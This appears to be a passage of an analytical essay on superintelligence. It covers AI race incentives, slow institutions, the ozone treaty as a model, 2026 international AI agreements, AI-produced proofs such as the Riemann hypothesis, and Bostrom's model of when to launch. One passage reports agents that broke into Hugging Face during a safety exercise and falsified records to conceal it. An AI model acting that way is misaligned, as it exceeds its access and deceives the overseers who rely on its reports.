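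President Trump's stated views are close to the worst case for caution. He has called warnings of an AI takeover a hoax and said that whoever wins the AI race wins, according to *Mỹ - Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* (2026), a report in the Hanoi newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. Someone who believes both would think that hurrying is nearly safe and that second place is worth little. Some company leaders are more worried. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for AI development to slow down, while those of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press on, according to HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. But even a chief executive who sincerely wants everyone to slow down may refuse to do it alone.

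Unlike A and B, real developers make many decisions over several years. A company that cuts corners may later lose customers or face retaliation, which can make cooperation worthwhile. That protection fails if the winner becomes too powerful for its rivals to retaliate. Letting rivals watch one another may not help either, because a team that learns it is just behind has a strong reason to take a risk. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between AI teams and found that the danger could rise when teams knew more about one another's progress.

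### Decisions that come too late

Institutions can also make a sensible decision too late for it to help. David Collingridge described the dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can easily change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and households depend on it and changing it is expensive.

The United Nations has moved slowly on AI even though its members broadly agreed on what to do. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026), member states called for an independent scientific panel on AI in September 2024, the General Assembly set it up in August 2025, and the panel released a preliminary report on July 1, 2026. This first assessment came 21 months after the call for a panel and included no rules. The panel concluded that AI was advancing rapidly.

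Delay matters more when a technology improves exponentially. If the length of the tasks AI can do doubled every six months, a rule that took two years to write would apply to systems that could do tasks sixteen times as long as those AI could do when drafting began. If AI also sped up AI research, the rule would be even further out of date.

But institutions can act quickly if they already have the power to do so. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, regulators around the world used their existing legal powers to ground the aircraft within days. Still, they acted only after a second crash, and the two had killed 346 people. Yudkowsky would say that a superintelligence might not leave anyone a chance to act after the first disaster.

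### How institutions exceed their members

Each of these failures has an institutional remedy, and large organisations routinely do things that none of their members could do or even fully understand. The essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* attributes this to how organisations split a project into parts, give different people authority over planning, carrying out and reviewing each part, and hold them accountable for the results. A bank doesn't have to know whether a clerk is honest if a second person checks the accounts. The essay proposes organising AI systems the same way, so that people could use superintelligent abilities without controlling every system's goals.

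Review works best when the reviewers can recognise bad work and don't gain by approving it. A bank can arrange that fairly easily for its clerks. Sovereign states find it harder because nobody above them can enforce the arrangement, but they have sometimes managed it.

The clearest example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that saved the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would break down high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Governments took until March 1985 to agree on the Vienna Convention, which required them to cooperate on research but not to cut CFCs. That May, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third.

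Governments moved quickly after that. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 its members agreed to phase them out completely, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010 and received money to help them change. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. Countries have eliminated about 99% of the substances that the treaty originally controlled. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level around 2066 over Antarctica and around 2040 over most of the world.

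Several conditions that helped the treaty succeed also hold for AI, at least partly. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and a few companies make the specialised chips that train leading AI models. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so refusing to join meant losing trade. An AI treaty could restrict trade in chips in the same way. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the United States currently restricts China's access to advanced chips to stay ahead. This gives China a reason to make its own.

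Cheating was also detectable. In 2018 scientists noticed that one banned CFC was declining in the air more slowly than expected, and they later traced much of the excess to eastern China, where emissions then fell. Inspectors could probably find a very large data centre from its electricity use, but they would have much more trouble finding a better training method, which can be sent to another country as a file.

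Other conditions are missing. Manufacturers could sell substitutes for CFCs, but nobody can offer a safe superintelligence as a substitute for a dangerous one. CFCs were a small part of their makers' business, and American officials calculated that preventing skin cancers was worth far more than replacing the gases would cost. In terms of the table, the United States gained from being careful even if others hurried. Governments that see AI as the key to national power are much more tempted to hurry. The ozone layer thinned slowly enough that a treaty too weak in 1987 could be made strong enough by 1992, but a superintelligence might leave no time for this kind of repair.

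### What governments and companies agreed in late 2026

By late 2026 many governments accepted that AI needed international oversight, but they had made few binding commitments. The most detailed agreement was the Paris Call of November 9, which President Emmanuel Macron of France arranged. The official text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), states that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone.

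ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) lists the signatories' main promises. Developers will disclose the known risks of their systems, let qualified outsiders evaluate them and build in ways to shut them down. The evaluations will cover loss of control as well as cyberattacks and weapons, and the signatories will publish results that aren't sensitive. Governments will give whistleblowers safe channels and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm. If the signatories did all this, outsiders could judge safety work much better than they can now.

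The Paris Call has no means of enforcement. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French announcement gives no timetable or penalties. Six countries signed, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and the signatories set no shared limits on risk. A company that thinks it will lose the race by being cautious still has rivals outside the agreement.

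After a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Neither government has said what counts as an incident or who would use the channel. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how bad an incident must be before one warns the other.

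Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Afterwards the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentions the military agreement, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither side has explained how it would work. Even if both governments keep to the agreement, it does not limit how powerful an AI either may build.

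On November 23 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, made a non-binding request that countries develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He suggested starting with shared safety measures and a testing regime, and told reporters that global institutions still reflect the world of 1945. His term was about to end, so he said he would recommend the matter to his successor. Trump has said that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology. American companies agreed to a voluntary code of conduct at the White House in September. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes the code as mainly self-regulation.

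Weak agreements don't prove failure, because stronger ones can follow. The Vienna Convention required no cuts in CFCs, yet the Montreal Protocol followed two and a half years later. But the United States, then the largest producer of CFCs, had signed the convention and then pushed for a stronger treaty. In contrast, neither of the two leading AI powers has signed the Paris Call, and one of them has publicly rejected binding international rules.

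### Institutional change as the place for effort

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree that present institutions need serious reform, but they do not see institutions only as a weakness. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, and they think the pace of that transformation depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They reject the idea that superintelligence would remove every obstacle. They also oppose treating existing professions and rules as fixed, because they think this would deny people much of AI's benefit.

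Kapoor and colleagues treat slow institutions as a problem that people can work on, and medicine is their main example. Enthusiasts predict that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases. Sceptics reply that an AI might discover drugs quickly, but clinical trials would still take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptics are right about the trials but should also ask whether people can make them faster without making them less safe, for example by testing some effects on computer models.

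Narayanan and Kapoor have good evidence that institutions can slow AI down. In an earlier essay, they found that AI use in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention, largely because complicated models are hard to test. This gives regulators more time than a list of new AI abilities suggests. Kapoor and colleagues also tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. If agents continue to fail at such research, an intelligence explosion is less likely to outpace every institution at once, though the researchers plan to repeat the test as models improve.

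Slow adoption offers less protection against an AI that causes harm before anyone has chosen to adopt it. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified records to hide their actions. Kapoor and colleagues could reply that this is why they want society to become more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. Better security would help against agents like these, but it is less clear that it would stop a superintelligence, which could look for weaknesses that no defender had considered.

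The institutions that need reform also have to approve it. A legislature that can't tell good safety research from bad may struggle to tell a good reform from a bad one. One way round this is to use AI. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building AI tools that help people weigh evidence, make deals and reach decisions, and having them in wide use before AI progress accelerates. Such tools could help negotiators find a treaty that leaves both sides better off, or check whether a rival is keeping to one. A government would need some way of knowing the tools were trustworthy before it relied on their advice.

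## The reply that difficulty is known only after a problem is solved

Anyone who calls superintelligence, or a safe version of it, beyond human ability is judging a problem that nobody has solved yet. In an online discussion of whether genetically enhanced people could design an AGI, one participant remarked that nobody can really say how difficult the job is until somebody has done it. Spelled out as a reply to pessimists, this is the retrospect argument:

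1. How hard a problem is depends on the best way of solving it.
2. Until somebody solves the problem, nobody knows what the best way is.
3. So nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem is.
4. So it is premature to call an unsolved problem beyond human ability.

Someone lost in a maze who has tried forty passages knows that those forty are dead ends, but the way out may still be miles long or just around the next corner. Similarly, people who work on a hard problem learn which of their ideas fail, but they learn little from this about ideas nobody has had yet.

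### Verdicts on flight and nuclear energy

In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He knew the subject better than almost anyone, and he was right about the method he knew, which was firing protons at atoms. Researchers in his laboratory had split atoms this way the year before, but nearly all the protons missed, so the beam used far more energy than the atoms released.

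The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech and soon thought of a different method. If an atom released two neutrons when one neutron split it, those two could split two more atoms, which would release four neutrons, and so on. After 80 doublings the reaction would split about 10<sup>24</sup> atoms at once, as many as in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard didn't know which element would do this. Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms split, and Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in Chicago four years later.

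Experts had made similar mistakes about flight. The astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in 1901 that a machine able to carry even one man would need a new metal or a new force of nature. He reasoned that doubling an aircraft's dimensions gives it four times the wing area but eight times the weight. In October 1903 the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew ten weeks later, with no new metal or force. They had learned to steer by twisting the wings, and had measured the lift of many wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Wilbur Wright later admitted that in 1901 he had told his brother people would not fly for fifty years.

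### Judging difficulty afterwards

*Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, gives reason to doubt that people can judge a problem's difficulty even after it is solved. Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some people read an account with no ending, while others read one that ended with one of the four outcomes, presented as the true one.

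People who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57%. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from 21% to 38% among people who believed the Gurkhas had won, and estimates for the two kinds of stalemate rose in the same way. The four outcomes can't all have been more likely than they looked, so knowing the ending made it seem more predictable than it was, and people were not simply learning from what had happened.

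In a second study that year, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students forecast the results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their forecasts. For events they believed had happened, about three quarters of the students remembered giving higher chances than they actually had. People therefore misremember how uncertain they were, which makes it harder to learn from their mistakes.

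Nuclear energy is an example of how hindsight can make a hard problem look easy. Fermi bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and almost certainly split some of the atoms, but the world's best physicists misread such experiments for four years. Yet Szilard's idea of a chain reaction fits in a sentence, and anyone who has read it may wonder how Rutherford missed it.

The example also shows an ambiguity in the retrospect argument. Its first premise is about the best solution, which may be short and simple, but whether a problem is beyond human ability depends on whether people can find a solution. A short route out of a maze can still take years to find. People who see a solution can tell how long it is, but not how likely anyone was to find it.

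### Problems that stayed hard

Newcomb's and Rutherford's predictions are famous because they were wrong. A list of experts who called something infeasible shortly before somebody did it leaves out the experts who were right, so it can't show how often such predictions are wrong.

In 1775, for example, the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would stop examining designs for perpetual-motion machines and proposed solutions to three ancient geometry problems, such as using only a straightedge and compass to draw a square with the same area as a given circle. Nobody had yet proved that the geometry problems were unsolvable, so the Academy relied mostly on the long record of failure. Pierre Wantzel proved it right about two of the problems in 1837, and Ferdinand von Lindemann about the third in 1882.

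Other experts have been too optimistic. The physicist Homi Bhabha predicted in 1955 that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. In December 2022 an American laboratory finally got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers delivered to the fuel, but the lasers drew roughly a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the reaction released. More than seventy years after Bhabha's prediction, no power station runs on fusion.

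Early AI researchers made the same kind of mistake. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. The theorem took until May 2026, if Quanta Magazine (2026) is right that OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture was the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. Simon and Newell were right that computers could do both, but each took several times as long as they predicted.

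A fair test would list the problems first and count the successes afterwards. OpenAI came fairly close to this in October 2026. *New Math from OpenAI* by Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the company asked a single model to try about 4,000 open mathematical problems, mostly with one prompt each. The model produced 722 manuscripts, which the company sorted into 372 families, and they included answers to 90 of the top 500 problems in one ranking by importance. The model left most of the 4,000 problems unsolved, but those failures aren't strong evidence that the remaining problems are beyond AI, because the successful attempts took only about three hours of computing each and OpenAI could have let the model work for much longer.

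### The mathematics of 2026

The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns how prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. About 25% of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only about 7.8% of those up to a million. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked this pattern to the zeta function and conjectured that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If he was right, the number of primes up to any point stays very close to a known estimate.

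People misjudged the problem's difficulty until shortly before a proof was announced. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, although it found a new result on a related question. Scientific American reported that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. On October 6, OpenAI released a proof of a weaker version, which Jonathan Keating of Oxford had never expected to see in his lifetime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Later that month, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, still thought that the full hypothesis needed something beyond current AI and might be resolved in about 2050. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof on November 20.

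Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge guided Claude towards a situation like a simpler "toy" problem, in which he had been combining two different ideas. The proof builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov had used on an easier relative of the hypothesis. Stepanov's method depends on repeated zeros, which mathematicians can detect by differentiating, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of differentiation. Claude's solution uses a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, and each link partly substitutes for a repeated zero. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, Claude proposed a chain of √*X* links, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

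Computer scientists had gone further with two other problems and adopted their difficulty as a working assumption. The first, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about *n*² steps. The second, all-pairs shortest paths, is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points, which takes about *n*³ steps. After decades without a substantial improvement, researchers assumed that no method could lower either exponent, and they used that assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too.

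In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both assumptions by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. The savings have no practical value at present. Even if each step took as long as before, the new 3SUM method would need a list of about 10<sup>376</sup> numbers to halve the work. But the assumption ruled out any such saving, however long the list.

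Both results rely on a faster way to calculate selected entries of a matrix product. Each entry comes from pairing a row of one number grid with a column of another, multiplying the pairs and adding the results. For a row (*p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>) and a column (*q*<sub>1</sub>, *q*<sub>2</sub>), the entry is *p*<sub>1</sub>*q*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>*q*<sub>2</sub>. Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, set *p*<sub>3</sub> = 0 and *q*<sub>3</sub> = −*q*<sub>1</sub> − *q*<sub>2</sub>, and start from this identity:

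Σ<sub>*j*=1,2,3</sub> [(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *p<sub>j</sub>*)(*y<sub>j</sub>* + *q<sub>j</sub>*) + (*x*<sub>2</sub> − *p<sub>j</sub>*)*y<sub>j</sub>*] − (*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>)(*y*<sub>1</sub> + *y*<sub>2</sub> + *y*<sub>3</sub>) = *p*<sub>1</sub>*q*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>*q*<sub>2</sub>

Anyone who remembers school algebra can check it. Each square bracket multiplies out to (*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>)*y<sub>j</sub>* + *x*<sub>1</sub>*q<sub>j</sub>* + *p<sub>j</sub>q<sub>j</sub>*. In the sum of the three brackets, the first terms cancel against the product after the minus sign, the second terms vanish because the *q*s add up to zero, and the third terms give the answer.

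The identity uses seven multiplications in place of two, but it holds for any *x*s and *y*s, so one can choose them to make the six products in the sum useful for other entries too. In Karingula and Lovett's scheme, each of those products is used in *k* entries, so an entry takes one multiplication of its own plus a 6/*k* share of the common ones. If *k* is 600 and every entry is wanted, that is about 1.01 multiplications per entry instead of 2. Longer rows take several rounds, each of which halves their length, so rows of 1,024 numbers need ten rounds and about 1.1 multiplications per entry. If only some entries are wanted, the method also skips every product that none of them uses. Preparing the numbers takes extra work, but comparatively little for long, thin grids.

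The Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, was among the problems OpenAI's model solved in October. It concerns how closely a fast method can approximate the best answer. Suppose a host wants to split guests between two rooms to separate as many feuding pairs as possible. A method from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard. According to Scott Aaronson's post *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof uses a completely new construction.

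### Beyond people, or only unsolved by them

Humans could probably have refuted the 3SUM assumption themselves. The refutation relies mainly on an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981 and a method that Don Coppersmith built on it in 1982. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. Claude found the right one by accident when an Anthropic employee asked it to check and improve some cryptographic constructions, and it needed no further human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the algorithm. Karingula and Lovett, who also had help from AI, dated their shorter proof October 14, nine days after the original.

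Human mathematicians also missed the counterexample to the unit distance conjecture partly because they weren't looking for it. Thomas Bloom, who reviewed the AI's full output, noted that most people who worked on the conjecture shared Erdős's belief that it was true and tried to prove it. In a passage that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reproduces in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, Bloom credits the AI with following paths that people might dismiss as a waste of time. Mathematicians improved substantially on the AI's result within weeks.

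Sometimes the only obstacle was choosing the right question. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in August, people found that models already on the market could solve at least one of them, but no one had thought to ask them before.

The Riemann hypothesis is a harder case. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil released an incomplete proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a New York Times report in which Brian Conrad, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, calls the proof credible and free of major gaps. But TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reports that several people soon used AI to find possible problems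 in it. Whether one person could prove the hypothesis without AI stays an open question unless Masullo can repair his proof.

Mathematicians also don't know yet whether Claude needed new ideas. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Tao said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Keating thinks at first glance that the proof has "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's weaker result, but his Oxford colleague James Maynard says it is too early to tell how much of the proof relies on existing techniques. So even after a problem is solved, experts can't immediately say how hard it was.

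Alpöge is more confident. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* reports that, four days after his announcement, he argued that the hypothesis "should be easy" and that any real difficulty in proving it is a fault in how mathematicians currently set things up. He may well be right that a short proof exists. But it took 167 years to find any proof, so he can't mean that it was easy to find, and Fischhoff's experiments are a good reason to be wary of judgments about difficulty from anyone who already knows the outcome.

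Following a proof is easier than finding one, but even following one is a struggle at present. Alpöge admits he isn't yet expert in the parts Claude worked out. He published the proof as 17 million lines of code for a computer to check, and Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify it, said mathematicians know the proof is correct but "just don't know what the proof is". The physicist Matt Strassler, in an October post collected on Planet Musings (2026), complains that most of OpenAI's papers are extremely difficult to read and that there are too few experts to digest them all.

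Much of these proofs' length turned out to be unnecessary. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that people had cut the Riemann proof to 300,000 lines, or 76,000 with extreme compression, and that some winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, were beginning to understand it. The 3SUM result went from an AI's session log to a few pages that a graduate student could follow. Nothing so far suggests that people can't eventually learn these proofs, although new ones could keep arriving faster than people can learn them.

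Whether any of these problems was "beyond humans" depends on which tools humans get to use. Alpöge didn't write most of the argument, but people built Claude and he gave it the problem. People could evidently prove the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, but nobody knows whether they ever would have without it.

### What a record of failure measures

A long record of failure is still some evidence that humans can't solve a problem, and probability theory shows how much. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that humans can't solve a problem, and that if they can, they take 50 years on average, with the same chance of success each year. The chance that nobody has solved it after *t* years is *e*<sup>−*t*/50</sup> if it is solvable and 1 if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, after *t* years of failure, the probability that humans can't solve it is 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*t*/50</sup>).

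| Years of failure | Chance of no solution yet, if humans can solve it | Chance that it is beyond humans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 82% | 55% |
| 50 | 37% | 73% |
| 150 | 5% | 95% |

So a decade of failure hardly matters, while 150 years of failure looks almost conclusive. But this result depends heavily on the assumption that a solvable problem of this kind takes 50 years on average. If the average were 500 years, 150 years of failure would raise the probability only to 57%. People rarely know the right average for an unsolved problem, and the retrospect argument is sound to that extent.

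The original figures, applied to the Riemann hypothesis, would have given a 97% chance in 2026 that proving it was beyond humans, just before a human and an AI proved it. The calculation is correct, but it treats everyone who has worked on the problem since 1859 as the same solver with the same tools.

To allow for better tools, we can split the 50% for "beyond humans" into a 25% chance that people can solve the problem only with some future tool and a 25% chance that they can't solve it even then. We would expect 150 years of failure with the old tools in either case, so that failure raises both probabilities equally, to about 48%. The record shows fairly convincingly that the old tools were not enough, but it doesn't show whether a future tool would be.

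Claude's failed attempt to prove the hypothesis in August 2026 illustrates the same point on a smaller scale. Three months later, Alpöge and Claude succeeded. The problem was the same, but the solver, meaning both the AI and the mathematician who guided it, had changed.

Years are also a poor measure of effort. A thousand people working for a year may learn more than one person working for a century, and failed attempts teach something only if they were serious. Christiano similarly calls MIRI's lack of success weak evidence about how hard alignment is, because society had put so little effort into the problem. Pessimists about alignment therefore need reasons that don't depend on the record of past attempts, and the retrospect argument is not an answer to such reasons. One is the argument that a superintelligence could prevent people from correcting their mistakes.

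### What people can know in advance

Taken strictly, the retrospect argument implies that it is always too early to call a problem beyond human ability, however many attempts have failed, because humans will never solve a problem that really is beyond them. This can't be right, because people sometimes know in advance that a problem is hard or impossible.

Proofs like Turing's are the clearest case of knowing a problem's difficulty without having solved it. We already know that no future programmer will write a general procedure for telling which programs stop. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture also shows that, unless P equals NP, a great many optimisation problems have no fast method for getting closer to the best answer.

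A weaker kind of result rules out particular methods. Long before 2026, researchers had proved that certain restricted kinds of algorithm could never solve 3SUM in fewer than *n*² steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that those theorems still hold, because their own algorithm isn't of the restricted kind. Such results can save people from pursuing approaches that won't work, but they mislead people who forget that they apply only to particular methods.

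People can also estimate difficulty in advance if they have a good theory. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published his rocket equation in 1903, more than fifty years before anyone reached orbit. It gives a rocket's gain in speed as the speed of its exhaust multiplied by the natural logarithm of its full mass divided by its empty mass. Getting into orbit takes a gain of about 9.4 kilometres a second, allowing for losses. With an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres a second, a single-stage rocket must weigh about 23 times as much full as empty. Engineers could see from this why orbit would be hard and why it would help to drop empty stages on the way up. Nobody has an equation like this for alignment, so neither side can calculate how hard it is.

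Without such a theory, ignorance counts against optimists as much as pessimists. If nobody can tell how hard alignment is until somebody has solved it, nobody can be confident that researchers will solve it in time. The participant in the online discussion made the remark against optimists, arguing that even if genetic engineering made the average person cleverer than Einstein, there would be no guarantee that such people could build an AGI.

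Recent forecasts of AI progress show that people judge difficulty badly in practice, mostly by overestimating it. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), by Benjamin Todd, scored 18 months of these forecasts. The public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined 90 billion dollars in annual revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached 100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

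The Riemann proof came too late for Todd's review but fits the pattern. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. One week before the proof, the forecast on the site Metaculus was still 2035. Afterwards, the odds on betting markets that P versus NP would be solved before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% within about a week. Mowshowitz considers this an overreaction, and people may now be underestimating how hard P versus NP is.

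Advance judgement still has some value despite these errors. Experts did better than the public, which they couldn't have done if nobody knew anything about difficulty beforehand. Eighteen months is also a short period, and the forecasts weren't independent, because one surprise about how fast AI was improving would have made most of them wrong together. Simon and Newell were wrong in the opposite direction for decades.

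The recent errors also affect the building claim and the safety claim differently. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including the work of improving AI. If he is right, superintelligence may be closer than most forecasters think, which counts against the building claim. An earlier arrival would also leave less time for alignment, where researchers have no test as decisive as a proof checker. If AI's abilities keep growing faster than people expect and alignment research doesn't speed up as much, the weaker version of the safety claim becomes more plausible, namely that researchers will not manage alignment before the first superintelligence arrives.

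## The argument for building superintelligence to solve what humans cannot

Some people who believe that certain problems are beyond human ability draw a hopeful conclusion: people should build a mind that can solve them. Good opened his 1965 paper with a version of this idea. DeepMind's mission, as Aguirre quotes it, is "to solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else". The argument from need goes like this:

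1. People cannot solve some vital problems on their own, such as ageing, many diseases, large-scale coordination and the risk of catastrophes.
2. A superintelligence could solve them.
3. People can build one safely enough.
4. So they should build one.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, give a cautious version of this argument. They think physics allows minds far above the human level, and that a superintelligence with humane values could prevent catastrophes and do "enormous good". On the third premise, they say only that giving a machine such values is challenging but "may be possible". They also expect machines to overtake people anyway, so they mainly argue for making the machines friendly rather than for building them quickly.

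Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a bolder claim in January 2025, when he wrote that superintelligent tools could speed up science "well beyond what we are capable of doing on our own", according to *OpenAI is turning its attention to 'superintelligence'*. By March 2026 he was also warning that AI would bring new threats no company could deal with alone, as TechRadar's *'AI will also present new threats to society'* (2026) reports. He still expected AI to help find cures for diseases.

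### Bostrom's timing model

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) gives the most detailed version of the argument. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill her at once, but without it she will die anyway. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that one could equally claim that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He considers only the interests of people alive now and leaves future generations for later work.

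His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence cured ageing and gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

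which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If a superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom's second model lets people wait while researchers make the launch safer. Each person has a constant yearly risk of dying, *m*<sub>0</sub> = 1/40 before the launch and *m*<sub>1</sub> = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at *p*<sub>0</sub> and falls at a steady rate *r*. Someone's expected remaining years if the launch happens at time *t* are

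*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>) / *m*<sub>0</sub> + *e*<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup> (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>) / *m*<sub>1</sub>

The first term is the years she can expect before the launch. The second is her chance of living until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. The best time to launch is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

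or immediately, if this comes out negative.

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. The best wait is then 8.1 months. A year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die during that year, and four fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so the gain and the loss are almost equal even in the first year. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years, which lowers the risk to about 19%. A fifth of the people alive today would die during that time, but each person's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch would be 64%, compared with 50% for an immediate launch.

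Bostrom also considers the possibility that safety research will speed up once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. In many of these cases, he finds that people should reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully.

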